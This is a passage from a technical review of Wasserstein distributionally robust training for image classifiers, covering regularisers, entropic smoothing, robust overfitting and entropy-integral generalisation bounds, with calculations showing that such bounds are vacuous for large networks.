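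Even these gains are hard to interpret, because part of the improvement may come from a weaker attack. Spectral normalisation makes networks flatter, and WRM's adversary moves images less when the network is flatter. The results for projected-gradient training are more informative, because the attack always had the same distance limit of 2.44. Spectral normalisation raised test accuracy in that setting from 50 to 62 per cent for AlexNet and from 49 to 55 per cent for ResNet. Other regularisers helped AlexNet less. Validation accuracy was 48 per cent without a regulariser, 52 with dropout, 54 with batch normalisation, 55 with weight decay and 60 with spectral normalisation.

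Spectral normalisation added little computation compared with running the adversary. For AlexNet, it lengthened ordinary training by 24 per cent but WRM training by only 2 per cent, from 3,076 to 3,151 seconds.

The experiments don't yield certificates. The penalty used on CIFAR-10 guarantees a single peak only if M is below about 0.1, but the layer-by-layer bound for a five-layer network capped at 1 is 5. Getting the guarantee would require much tighter caps or a penalty about 50 times as high, which would make the adversary far weaker.

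### Smoothing the adversary's choice

A regulariser can also act on the adversary. In the standard problem, the adversary moves each example to its single best destination, which is hard to find when the loss has many peaks. Entropic regularisation penalises the adversary for concentrating on one destination. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) study a version with a reference plan, in which Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ scatters each example around its original position. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the adversary's transport plan and the reference plan.

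The robust surrogate then changes from a maximum to a smooth average:

τ · log E[exp((ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²)/τ)], with z drawn from the noise around z₀

The exponential gives most of the weight to points where the loss minus the cost is high. The formula approaches the original surrogate as τ shrinks, because the highest point dominates, and approaches a plain average over the noise as τ grows. In the quadratic example with z₀ = 1, γ = 6 and σ = 0.2, the smoothed surrogate is 1.134 at τ = 0.04 and 1.189 at τ = 0.004, while the unsmoothed value is 1.2.

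The smoothed worst-case loss is always lower than the original one, so it can't certify the original problem. Azizian and colleagues instead prove that if σ and τ are proportional to the radius and the radius lies in a suitable range, the smoothed worst-case loss on the training data is, with high probability, an upper bound on the average loss over the population with Gaussian noise added. The guarantee also covers shifted distributions, but only those within a given regularised Wasserstein distance of the population, and this distance may be nonzero even between the population and itself. The theorem applies to networks with smooth activations such as tanh, and requires the weights and data to be bounded.

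The average is also hard to estimate by sampling. For a 784-pixel image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel moves the image a distance of about 1.4, but typically only about 0.05 in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Most samples therefore miss the damaging perturbations. The logarithm of a sample average also tends to be too low, so a naive estimate tends to understate the risk.

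### Robust overfitting and the 2025 remedy

None of the slope penalties directly addresses robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training. To counter it, Liu and colleagues introduced a Kullback-Leibler allowance, which lets the adversary reweight the images after perturbing them within a Wasserstein radius. The divergence from equal weights to the new ones must be at most η. The reweighting accounts for the fact that hard cases may be rarer in the sample than in the population.

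During training, the program perturbs each batch with the soft-limit method of Bui and colleagues, solves a small convex problem to find a weight for each perturbed image, and updates the network on the weighted loss. If nine of ten perturbed images have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 3, setting η = 0.1, as in most of the experiments, raises the tenth image's weight from 10 to about 28 per cent and the weighted average loss from 1.2 to about 1.56.

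The certificate states that the worst-case loss over both moves is an upper bound on the true expected loss, for all weights of the network at once, except with probability at most

e^(−ηn) · (4/δ)^m

Here δ is the radius divided by one plus the diameter of the data space (for p = 1), and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover that space. A second version applies to attacked test data if the training radius is slightly larger than the attacker's. Neither version depends on the number of weights in the network or on a Lipschitz constant.

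m is far too large. With 50,000 images, η = 0.1 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, δ is at most 4/255, and the failure probability is below 1 only if m is below about 900. About 900 images would therefore have to represent every possible CIFAR-10 photograph to within four grey levels at every pixel. The theorem also lets the adversary put new probability anywhere in the data space, up to 9.5 per cent of the total at η = 0.1, whereas the program only reweights the images in the batch. The program therefore computes a lower loss than the one in the certificate.

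The practical results are better. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step projected-gradient attack of 8/255 per pixel, for a ResNet-18 trained for 200 passes through the data. The third method, an earlier one, combines a Kullback-Leibler allowance with a different measure of perturbation.

| Training method | Clean images | Attacked, best during training | Attacked, at the end | Drop |
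|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected-gradient | 84.8 | 52.9 | 45.2 | 7.8 |
| Bui and colleagues | 83.9 | 53.2 | 46.6 | 6.6 |
| Earlier Kullback-Leibler method | 84.0 | 51.2 | 47.3 | 3.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.3 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 3.4 |

The new method roughly halves the drop and gives the most robust network at the end of training. At that point, it leads the method of Bui and colleagues by 2.0 points here and by 1.3 under AutoAttack. On a larger network, it reduces the drop from 6.8 to 2.6 points, but on CIFAR-100 only from 7.3 to 5.9.

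But if the developer keeps the best network seen during training, the method of Bui and colleagues is 1.3 points more accurate under attack than the new method. It is also slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 and with the larger network. The new method is therefore most useful when the developer can't spare data to identify the best stopping point. A larger allowance reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on clean images, from 84.8 per cent at η = 0 to 80.4 per cent at η = 0.2.

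## Bounding the loss on unseen data with the entropy integral

When Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet with WRM, it correctly classified almost all the perturbed training images but only 61 per cent of the perturbed test images. A worst-case loss computed around the training images would not have shown this gap. Training had fitted the weights to those images, so they were no longer a fair test of how the network would perform on unseen ones.

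Selecting the best of many models can mislead even when none is better than chance. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models on ten examples, and each model guesses between two labels at random. Each model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one does. A developer who keeps that model sees no errors, yet it will be wrong on about half of new examples. Scoring the models by their robust surrogate instead of their ordinary loss doesn't remove the problem, because the lowest average surrogate can also be partly luck.

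If the loss lies between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a model chosen before seeing the examples, the population average loss exceeds the average over n examples by at most B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing δ equally among N models extends the bound to all of them and replaces log(1/δ) with log(N/δ). With B = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 1 per cent, the bound is 0.007 for one model and 0.014 for a million. But a network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so counting them is useless without a way to group similar ones.

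### Covering numbers and the entropy integral

The covering number N(u) of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within u of at least one of them. Suppose the losses are ℓ(θ; z) = θz, with θ and z both between 0 and 1. Two of these losses differ most at z = 1, by |θ − θ'|. For u = 0.1, five functions are enough, with θ equal to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ten are needed for u = 0.05, and one is enough for u = 0.5 or more. In general, N(u) is 1/(2u) rounded up.

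The entropy integral adds up the capacity of the class at all these resolutions:

J = ∫ √(log N(u)) du, over all u from 0 upwards

In the example, J is about 0.54. N(u) goes to infinity as u goes to zero, but the square root of its logarithm grows slowly enough that the area under the curve is finite.

Now suppose the data space has 100 regions and the loss is constant in each, at a level between 0 and 1 set by a separate weight. A cover has to account for every combination of levels, so the covering number is the earlier one raised to the power of 100. At u = 0.1 that is 5^100, or about 10^70. But its logarithm is only 100 times as large as before, and the square root of the logarithm 10 times as large, so J is about 5.4. In this class, the entropy integral grows as the square root of the number of weights.

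### Why the distance is a supremum

The covering numbers in this section use the supremum norm, which is the largest difference between two functions over all possible data points. Ordinary learning theory can often use a distance measured on the data alone, such as the average difference between the functions over the training examples, which tends to give smaller covering numbers. That doesn't work here because the adversary can move points to places where there are no data.

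Lee and Raginsky use their earlier example of f₀ and f₁ to show the problem with measuring capacity only on the data. With a small sample, the minimax learner may pick the brittle f₁, whose loss is 0 on the data but α just outside it. The resulting loss grows with α, but a capacity measure computed on the data would be the same for every α. In the supremum norm, the distance between f₀ and f₁ grows with α, and so does the entropy integral.

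The supremum has the disadvantage of counting differences that may never matter. For example, two networks that agree on every photograph but disagree on random static are far apart in this norm.

### The theorem of Sinha and colleagues

Suppose that the loss is at most B in absolute value for all weights and all data points. Sinha and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the n examples, every θ, ρ and γ satisfies

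sup over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + E_P̂ₙ[φγ(θ; Z)] + εₙ(t)

The left side is the worst-case loss around the population, which is what the developer wants to know. On the right, γρ is the price of the adversary's whole budget, and E_P̂ₙ[φγ(θ; Z)] is the average surrogate on the training data, which WRM minimises. The last term is the allowance for sampling error:

εₙ(t) = b₁ (B/√n) ∫ √(log N(Bu)) du + b₂B√(t/n), with u from 0 to 1

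Here b₁ and b₂ are constants whose values the theorem doesn't give. The integral stops at 1 because the zero function alone covers the class at resolution B. Multiplying the integral by B gives the entropy integral J, so the capacity part of the allowance is b₁J/√n.

This formula corrects the one printed by Sinha and colleagues, which has γ√B instead of B in front of the integral. Measuring the loss in units 100 times smaller should multiply every term by 100, but it multiplies the printed term by 1,000 because γ and B both increase by a factor of 100. The proof they outline gives B. With a penalty of γ = 100 and B = 1, the printed allowance for capacity would be 100 times too large.

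At the achieved radius, γρ plus the average surrogate equals the worst-case loss around the training data, so the theorem bounds the population worst-case loss by the training worst-case loss plus εₙ(t).

Requiring B to be finite is a real restriction because cross-entropy has no upper limit. For example, a network that gives the correct label a probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 21. The developer therefore has to bound the weights and inputs, or cap the loss.

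### When the model has finitely many weights

A corollary replaces the covering number with the number of weights, d. Suppose the loss changes at a rate of at most G as the weights change, and the weights lie in a set of diameter S. If two settings of the weights are within u/G of each other, their losses are within u at every data point. A cover of the weights therefore gives a cover of the losses, and

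N(u) ≤ (1 + GS/u)^d

The logarithm is proportional to d. Taking B = GS + B₀, where B₀ bounds the loss at one reference setting of the weights, and integrating gives

εₙ(t) = b₁B√(d/n) + b₂B√(t/n)

(The printed corollary again has √B in the capacity term.) The number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the error the same. Neither the adversary's radius nor the dimension of the data appears in εₙ(t), although both G and B can depend on the data space.

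Sinha and colleagues also prove that the achieved radius on the training data is close to its population value, with an error of order √(d/n). The result requires γ to exceed the smoothness threshold, so that each worst-case perturbation changes gradually as the weights change. Close to the threshold, a small change in the weights can move a perturbation far, and the guarantee fails. With enough data, the result also ensures that the achieved radius on the training set is positive unless the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere.

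### How the proof works

Duality holds for a Wasserstein ball centred at any distribution, including P₀, so the population worst-case loss is deterministically at most γρ + E_P₀[φγ]. It remains to bound the largest amount, over all θ, by which E_P₀[φγ] can exceed E_P̂ₙ[φγ]. This difference doesn't depend on ρ, so the same bound covers every radius without becoming looser.

The next step shows that the surrogates have no more capacity than the losses. Suppose ℓ(θ; z) and ℓ(θ'; z) differ by at most u for every z, and let z* be the adversary's best destination from z₀ under θ. Then

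φγ(θ; z₀) = ℓ(θ; z*) − γc(z*, z₀) ≤ ℓ(θ'; z*) + u − γc(z*, z₀) ≤ φγ(θ'; z₀) + u

Exchanging θ and θ' gives the opposite inequality, so the surrogates also differ by at most u. Any cover of the losses therefore gives a cover of the surrogates with the same size and radius. The argument needs the supremum norm because it compares the losses at z*, which could be anywhere in the data space.

Lee and Raginsky then use symmetrisation, which attaches a random plus or minus sign to each example's surrogate. The expected largest gap between the population and training averages is at most twice the expected largest signed average over the class. The signed terms mostly cancel for a single function, but a rich class usually contains some function that matches the signs, so the largest signed average measures how well the class can fit noise.

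Chaining bounds this quantity by approximating each function with the nearest member of a coarse cover, then correcting the approximation with a cover twice as fine, and so on. Finer covers have more members but need smaller corrections. If two functions differ by at most u, their signed averages typically differ by about u/√n, and the largest of N such differences is about u√(2 log N)/√n. The sum of the correction sizes, each multiplied by its √(log N), therefore approximates the entropy integral J. The resulting bound is 12J/√n, which symmetrisation doubles to 24J/√n. A union bound over a single fine cover would be simpler, but for a class with d weights it would add a factor of about √(log n).

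The argument so far concerns the expected gap over training sets, but the developer has only one training set. If the loss lies between 0 and B, replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most B/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, the gap therefore exceeds its expected value by more than B√(t/(2n)) with probability at most e^(−t). For 60,000 examples, B = 1 and 99 per cent confidence, this excess term is only 0.006, so nearly all of the allowance usually comes from the entropy integral.

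The theorem covers all penalties γ simultaneously, but Sinha and colleagues prove it only for a fixed γ. Their proof is enough for a developer who chooses γ before seeing the data. A developer who compares 100 penalties can add log 100, or about 4.6, to t.

### Lee and Raginsky's constants

Lee and Raginsky fill this gap and give explicit constants. For losses between 0 and B, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2s²), the population worst-case loss of every model in the class is at most

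min over γ ≥ 0 of {(γ + 1)r^p + E_P̂ₙ[φγ] + B√(log(γ + 1)/n)} + 24J/√n + Bs/√n

They apply the fixed-penalty result at every whole number k, with a failure probability of e^(−2s²)/k² each time. These probabilities add up to less than 2e^(−2s²). Rounding any other penalty up to the next whole number adds at most r^p to the bound. At γ = 99 and n = 60,000, the logarithmic term is about 0.009B, so choosing the penalty after seeing the data loosens the bound only slightly. They also prove the inequality with the population and the sample exchanged, which limits how much the worst-case loss on the training data can exceed the population worst-case loss.

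For n = 60,000, the capacity term 24J/√n is about 0.05 in the one-weight example and 0.53 in the 100-region example, where the loss can't exceed 1. In the corollary for d weights, the constant 24 becomes about 27, so the capacity term is about 27B√(d/n).

Another of their theorems concerns the model that minimises the worst-case loss over a ball of fixed radius r around the training data. It bounds how much higher this model's population worst-case loss is than that of the best model in the class. If every loss in the class has Lipschitz constant at most L and the data space has diameter D, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most

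48J/√n + 48LD^p/(√n · r^(p−1)) + 3B√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

The constant doubles because the cover must now include the penalty as well as the model. The best penalty lies between 0 and L/r^(p−1), and the middle term comes from covering that interval. The interval has length L at every radius r when p = 1, but it grows without limit as r shrinks when p > 1. With L = D = 1, n = 60,000 and p = 2, the middle term is about 2 at r = 0.1 and 20 at r = 0.01.

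This growth comes from the method of proof, because the problem becomes ordinary training as r goes to zero, and ordinary training has no such term. Lee and Raginsky offer a simpler bound for small radii. If a model trained in the ordinary way has Lipschitz constant L, its excess worst-case loss is at most its excess ordinary loss plus Lr. At L = 1 and r = 0.01, ignoring the adversary during training adds at most 0.01 to the bound. More data can't reduce the Lr term, so at any fixed radius the minimax bound is better with enough data.

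They also prove a version in which most of the losses can be as jagged as those in the f₁ example. Only one model needs a loss that grows no faster than a constant C₀ times the p-th power of the distance from some point. In regression with squared error, the model that always predicts zero meets this condition. The middle term becomes

24C₀(2D)^p (1 + (D/r)^p)/√n

It falls as the radius grows, because a stronger adversary makes brittle models easier to reject. But it increases without limit as the radius approaches zero, even for p = 1.

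Lee and Raginsky's worked example is a network with a single unit, trained with squared error and p = 1. Suppose it has ten inputs and a tanh activation, the input and weight vectors have length at most 1, and the targets lie between −1 and 1. With 60,000 examples, the capacity and penalty terms add up to about 10, which is more than the largest possible loss of 4.

The entropy integral can be finite even for a class with infinitely many parameters. They show this for functions built from Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps of a chosen width, but their constant contains a factor of (32 + 2560m/σ²)^((m+1)/2) for data of dimension m in a ball of radius 1 and kernels of width σ. With σ = 1 and ten dimensions, this factor exceeds 10^24. The bound can therefore still depend on the dimension of the data through the class of models, even though the theorem has no separate term for it.

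The same method gives a guarantee for a model trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. If the radius is at least the distance from the source to the target, the model's loss on the target exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most 2Lr plus the three terms of the Lipschitz bound, with a small adjustment for the confidence of the distance estimate. Unlike earlier bounds for this problem, this one has no term for the model's performance on the source.

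### A transport map for the pointwise adversary

*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2019) uses the minimax approach to bound the loss under ordinary adversarial attacks. For a given model, a transport map sends each example (x, y) to (x*, y), where x* is the input with the highest loss that the pointwise adversary can reach from x. Applying this map to the population distribution gives a new distribution. The model's loss on the new distribution without an attack equals its loss on the original distribution under attack.

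The new distribution depends on the model, so standard learning theory doesn't apply directly. But every such distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, as Staib and Jegelka also found, so the worst-case loss over that ball bounds the loss under attack.

Tu and colleagues take p = 1 and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss under attack is at most

average training loss + λ⁺ε + 48J/√n + 12√π · ΛD/√n + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

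They write 24 instead of 48 because they define the entropy integral at half the resolution, which doubles its value. λ⁺ is the smallest penalty at which the adversary gains nothing by moving any training example, and it is at most the Lipschitz constant L. Λ is the length of an interval that contains the best penalty for every model in the class and every sample. It is at most the smaller of L and B/ε, so the term falls when the adversary is very strong. They explain that very different models may perform equally badly against such an adversary.

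They also state that Λ goes to zero with ε, so that the bound becomes the usual one for ordinary training. This seems to hold only for a single model. As ε decreases, each model's interval shrinks towards its own λ⁺, but Λ has to span the intervals of the whole class. For the losses θz with θ between 0 and 1, λ⁺ is normally θ, so the intervals together still cover 0 to 1 and Λ remains equal to L.

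For a network, the capacity term is proportional to the product of the caps on the layers' spectral norms and to the width of the widest layer. It also has a factor that depends on each layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, but no separate factor for the number of classes. Based on the bound, a developer could regularise training by minimising the average loss plus ε times an upper limit on λ⁺.

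Tu and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the map with the worst distribution in the ball may make the bound loose. In the earlier example with nine slopes of 1 and one of 10, a pointwise adversary with ε = 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.19, but λ⁺ε is 1.

### The plotted certificate

Sinha and colleagues plotted their certificate against the worst-case loss on test data for two trained networks, one for the synthetic problem with a circular boundary and one for MNIST. They drew the test curve by running the adversary on the test examples at a series of penalties. Each run gives an average transport cost and, by duality, the worst-case loss at the radius equal to that cost. For a fixed γ, the certificate γρ + E_P̂ₙ[φγ] is a straight line in ρ. In both plots it lies above the test curve and is almost tight near the radius achieved in training. They also plotted the MNIST comparison with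 γ halved.

All three plots leave out εₙ(t), so the line is a bound for the training examples only, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will lie above a curve for new data. The plots are still useful evidence that the sampling error was small for these networks, much as a good test score is for an ordinary model.

The test curve may also be too low at large radii, because these correspond to low penalties, where the search may miss the worst perturbations.

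Putting εₙ(t) back would require a value for b₁ and a bound on the covering numbers of the network.

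## Checking whether the bound is vacuous for a large network

To extend the certificate to unseen data, we need a value for the sampling allowance. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, its worst-case value is at most 1, so an allowance of 1 or more makes the bound vacuous. Sinha and colleagues leave the constant b₁ unspecified, but Lee and Raginsky give the capacity term as 24J/√n, where J is the entropy integral, so we can check it with a short calculation.

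### Counting parameters

Suppose a network has d parameters and the log covering number of its losses at scale u is d·log(1/u). At u = 0.1, this allows each parameter ten distinguishable settings. The assumption is generous to the network. It roughly corresponds to GS = 1 in the corollary for d weights, where GS limits how much the loss can change across the allowed weights. Then

J = √d · ∫ √(log(1/u)) du = √d · √π/2 ≈ 0.886√d, with u from 0 to 1

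The capacity term is therefore about 21.3√(d/n), which is below 1 only if n exceeds about 452d.

| Network | Parameters | Training examples | Capacity term | Examples needed to bring it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest that passes on MNIST | 130 | 60,000 | 0.99 | 59,000 |
| Small image classifier | 100,000 | 60,000 | 27 | 45 million |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50,000 | 315 | 5 billion |

Even a term just below 1 is of little use. Reducing it to 0.1 requires 100 times as many examples, or about 45,000 per parameter, so the 60,000 examples in the MNIST training set are enough for a model with only one parameter.

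The networks in the original experiments also fail the test. The one for the circular boundary has hidden layers of four and two units. With a single output, it has 25 weights and biases, so it needs about 11,000 examples to pass. The MNIST network has kernels of 8 by 8, 6 by 6 and 5 by 5. Even with only one filter per layer, these would have 125 weights, and the output layer for ten digits would add at least ten more. The MNIST network therefore fails with any number of filters.

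A less generous value of GS raises the number of examples required per parameter, but slowly, because GS enters the bound through a logarithm. The requirement rises from 452 to about 4,500 at GS = 1,000, and to about 8,500 at GS = 1,000,000.

### Could a sharper calculation rescue the bound?

The constant 24 comes from the proof method, and a better proof might reduce it. Even with a constant of 1, the capacity term for the ResNet-18 would still be 13, because the network has 220 parameters per training image.

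Counting parameters also exaggerates capacity somewhat, since different weights can give the same function. For example, reordering the 512 units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the output. The 512! possible orderings could reduce the log covering number by about 2,700 for that layer, but the ResNet-18's log covering number is about 25 million at u = 0.1.

Ignoring small differences between functions doesn't help much either. Even if the developer treats losses that differ by 0.5 as equal (u = 0.5), the log covering number is 7.6 million. Dividing that by 50,000 and taking the square root gives about 12, so the class is still too rich.

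A more basic obstacle is that the theorem covers every setting of the weights at once, including settings that training would never reach. Suppose that some setting classifies all 50,000 training images correctly by memorising them, but only guesses among the ten classes on new images. Its error rate is 0 on the training set and 90 per cent on new data. Any bound that adds the same allowance to the training error of every model must then have an allowance of at least 0.9. If a network is large enough to memorise its training set, this kind of bound can therefore be uninformative however carefully we choose the constants. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, suggest sharpening such constants by taking into account that the optimisation procedure selects only a small set of solutions.

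### Separating the criticisms

Sinha and colleagues attribute the size of their bounds to covering numbers and dimension. Azizian and colleagues describe the error terms in that work as non-negligible, and add that Lee and Raginsky's guarantees degenerate as the radius goes to zero. Kumar and colleagues object that bounds of this kind depend on a Lipschitz constant that can grow rapidly in deep networks. The search for the worst perturbation may also fail, and these problems need different remedies.

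The network's capacity makes the allowance for sampling error large, but the allowance shrinks as the developer collects more data and would disappear if the developer knew the population distribution.

A large Lipschitz constant can make the certificate vacuous even with unlimited data. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the simple certificate adds L·r to the average loss, so it is vacuous once r reaches 1/L. If L is a million, which is the order of magnitude of the upper bounds for AlexNet, the certificate is useful only for radii below 0.000001, or about 1/4000 of one grey level in a single pixel.

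The objection applies less directly to the theorem of Sinha and colleagues, which requires a bounded loss but no Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. Slopes still matter because the developer has to compute the surrogate, and the search is guaranteed to have a single peak only if γ exceeds M/2, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The certificate includes γρ, or γr² for squared distance, so it is vacuous once r reaches √(2/M). That limit is 0.14 for M = 100 and 0.0014 for M = 1,000,000. The developer can reduce both L and M during training with spectral normalisation.

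A failed search instead makes the computed number too small, so the certificate looks tight but may be false. The earlier repair, which assigns the highest possible loss to every image that fails the curvature check, loosens the certificate. With a loss capped at 1, the repair adds at most 0.02 at the main MNIST setting but could add more than 0.1 at half the penalty. For a ReLU network, no image has the guarantee, so the repair assigns every image a loss of 1 and gives the trivial bound of 1.

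### The guarantees of March 2026

Recent theory has improved how bounds handle the adversary more than how they handle capacity. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) prove bounds for a much wider range of transport costs than earlier work. Their results cover the soft limits that Bui and colleagues use, which leave a free zone of radius δ around each image. They also cover TRADES and MART, if the unchanged copy of the image is treated as part of the label.

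Their main theorem concerns the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the class can achieve. With high probability, the value for the training data differs from the value for the population by at most

2Dₙ + B√(log(1/δ')/(2n))

in either direction taken separately. Here B is the highest possible loss and δ' is the permitted chance of failure. Dₙ is 12/√n times an entropy integral in the supremum norm. That integral covers the surrogates at every penalty γ, so it must account for both the choice of model and the choice of penalty.

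Because γ can be any positive number, a finite cover can't space points evenly over its whole range. Birrell and Shen solve this by showing that the surrogate barely changes once γ is large enough. With a very high penalty, the adversary hardly leaves the free zone, so one function can represent the surrogates for all penalties above some threshold. The cover needs evenly spaced points only below that threshold.

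When the cost of a soft limit rises as the q-th power of the distance beyond δ, the penalty multiplies the covering number by a factor of order u^(−q). The vacuity test assumes that each parameter contributes a factor of 1/u, so the adversary adds about as much capacity as q extra parameters. Adding a linear term to the cost reduces this to about one parameter. With a hard limit, the penalty contributes nothing, and 2Dₙ equals Lee and Raginsky's 24J/√n.

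These bounds don't depend on the radius. In the earlier example of Lee and Raginsky's result for the trained model, the penalty term rose from about 2 to 20 as r fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The corresponding term in the new theorem is at most about 0.25 at every radius, if the cover's allowed error is split equally between the model and the penalty. The equal split makes the capacity term up to about 40 per cent larger, and an uneven split reduces this increase.

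The remaining problem is the network's size. A ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, so two more make no difference, and its capacity term is still at least 315. The term for the trained model's excess over the best model in the class is 4Dₙ, or at least 630. Birrell and Shen reasonably conclude that robust training doesn't significantly weaken the statistical bounds compared with ordinary training, but the bounds for ordinary training were already vacuous at this size.

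They also give the first such analysis of adversaries that reweight examples as well as moving them. If Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the reweighting, the confidence term contains a factor of e^M/p₀, where M now stands for the highest possible transport cost and p₀ is slightly below the share of the rarest class. With ten equally common classes, 60,000 examples and M = 10, the term exceeds 600 at any useful level of confidence. If the cost is squared distance, M can in principle be as high as 784 for MNIST images. The theorem shows that the error vanishes with enough data, but for images with this cost it gives no useful bound, even for a model class with very few parameters.

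### Does a radius of order 1/√n avoid capacity?

Another group of results aims for an exact guarantee, in which the worst-case loss around the training data is itself an upper bound on the true expected loss, with no separate allowance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn achieved this by making the ball large enough to contain the population distribution, but its radius shrinks only as n^(−1/m) for data of dimension m. Later results need a radius of order 1/√n.

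Gao proves a nearly exact version for Wasserstein distances of order 1 to 2. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the true loss of every model is at most its worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n. The "curse of dimensionality" that the paper's title refers to breaking concerns the dimension of the data, not the number of parameters. To make the result hold for all models at once, Gao uses covering numbers or a localised measure of capacity that considers models with similar slopes together.

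An exact guarantee for a whole class of models still depends on the class's capacity. Suppose one model in the class has a training loss of 0.1 and a true loss of 0.5. An exact guarantee requires the model's worst-case loss to be at least 0.5, so the adversary must be able to raise the loss on the training data by 0.4. If the loss has Lipschitz constant 2, an adversary with radius r can raise it by at most 2r, so r must be at least 0.2. In general, if the Lipschitz constant is L, r must be at least the largest gap between true and training loss in the class, divided by L. Capacity measures how large that gap can be, so a richer class needs a larger radius.

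Azizian and colleagues remove the remainder for smooth losses and squared distance. Their distance radius r must lie between a lower limit r₀ of order 1/√n and an upper limit that depends on the class and the population. The guarantee also covers shifted populations up to a distance of √(r(r − r₀)), which is about 0.17 if r is 0.2 and r₀ is 0.05. The main theorem doesn't give a number for r₀, whose constant depends on the class of losses. In the proof, that constant comes from the largest gap between population and sample averages over all models, which depends on the capacity of the model class.

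The radius has an upper limit because too large a radius makes the problem meaningless. The critical radius ρ_c is the smallest average transport cost, over all models in the class, of moving the data to where a model's loss is highest. At or beyond ρ_c, the adversary can raise at least one model's loss to its maximum whatever the original data were, so the worst-case loss is still a valid upper bound but a trivial one.

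Le and Malick extend the exact guarantee to nonsmooth losses, including those of ReLU networks, and print the constants. Their radius is in units of transport cost and must exceed α/√n, where for a loss between 0 and 1

α ≥ 48(1 + 1/λ)(J + 2/λ)

and λ is a positive constant that keeps the best penalty away from zero. Capacity has therefore moved into the radius. Even without the terms in 1/λ, the vacuity test gives a required radius of at least 42.5√(d/n).

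For the small classifier with 100,000 parameters and 60,000 examples, the required radius is about 55. With squared distance as the transport cost, the typical displacement would be 7.4, while the average length of an MNIST image is 9.21. For the ResNet-18, the required radius is about 630. Turning a CIFAR-10 image uniformly grey moves it a squared distance of at most 768, since each of its 3,072 colour values changes by at most 0.5. With a radius of 630, the adversary could therefore replace at least 82 per cent of the training images with identical grey squares.

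The theorem's condition on the sample size is stricter still. It requires n to exceed 16(α + β)²/ρ_c², where the second constant β is at least 96J/λ. This ensures that the minimum radius is comfortably below the critical one. For a loss of at most 1, the best penalty at radius ρ can't exceed 1/ρ. Since 2λ is a lower limit on that penalty at radii up to ρ_c/4, λ is at most 2/ρ_c. Substituting this into the condition cancels the critical radius and leaves

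n > 82,944J² ≈ 65,000d

This exact guarantee needs at least 65,000 examples per parameter, while Lee and Raginsky's capacity term needs 452 per parameter to fall below 1. Under the same covering assumption, the MNIST training set is too small for the exact guarantee even with a single parameter.

In linear models, λ can greatly affect the required radius. Le and Malick estimate that, for logistic regression, 1/λ is at most 8(1 + e^(DΩ))/ω, where D is the diameter of a ball containing the data, and ω and Ω are the smallest and largest squared lengths of the weight vector. With D = 2 and ω = Ω = 1, this upper limit is about 67. Using 67 for 1/λ in α gives a required radius of more than 1,700 for 60,000 examples, but the squared distance between any two data points is at most 4. A sharper estimate of λ could greatly reduce the required radius.

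The exact guarantee can also overstate the true loss. For a loss with Lipschitz constant L and squared distance as the transport cost, Le and Malick show that the excess is at most L√(ρ + α/√n) when the radius is well below the critical one. At the smallest permitted radius, this limit shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

### Bounds based on weight norms

A bound can also measure capacity by the size of the weights instead of their number. Many such bounds use Rademacher complexity, the expected largest signed average from the symmetrisation step. The adversarial version replaces each example's loss with the highest loss a pointwise adversary can cause.

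This works reasonably well for linear models. Chu reviews a 2019 bound by Yin and colleagues for an attack that changes each of m inputs by at most ε. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most W and there are n training examples, the attack adds at most εW√(m/n) to the complexity. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and 60,000 images, this is about 0.011W, or 0.11 for a weight vector of length 10.

For deep networks, the bounds still depend on architecture. Chu reports that a bound by Xiao and colleagues from 2022 contains, besides the weight norms and the diameter of the data, a factor of

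h√(K log K)/√n

for a network with K layers of width h. A network whose K weight matrices are all h by h has d = Kh² weights, so this factor equals √(d/n)·√(log K). Although the bound is based on norms, its dependence on architecture grows slightly faster than the parameter count in the vacuity test.

Chu uses the dimensions of GPT-3 (96 layers and a width of 12,288) and assumes a billion examples. The factor is 8.13, while a comparable factor from bounds for ordinary training, hK^(3/2)/√n, is about 365. Both figures omit the norms and constants, so neither is a complete bound.

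In practice, larger networks don't necessarily generalise worse. Chu trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with a single-step attack, varying the width, the depth and the number of pixels and averaging over ten runs. The gap between training and test accuracy didn't grow sharply with width or depth. For Chu's standard network, with four layers and a width of 1,024, the factor above is about 76, while a gap in accuracy can't exceed 1. The experiment doesn't make the bound tighter, but it suggests that the bound's growth with network size reflects a weakness of the bound more than of the networks.

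### The concave certificate

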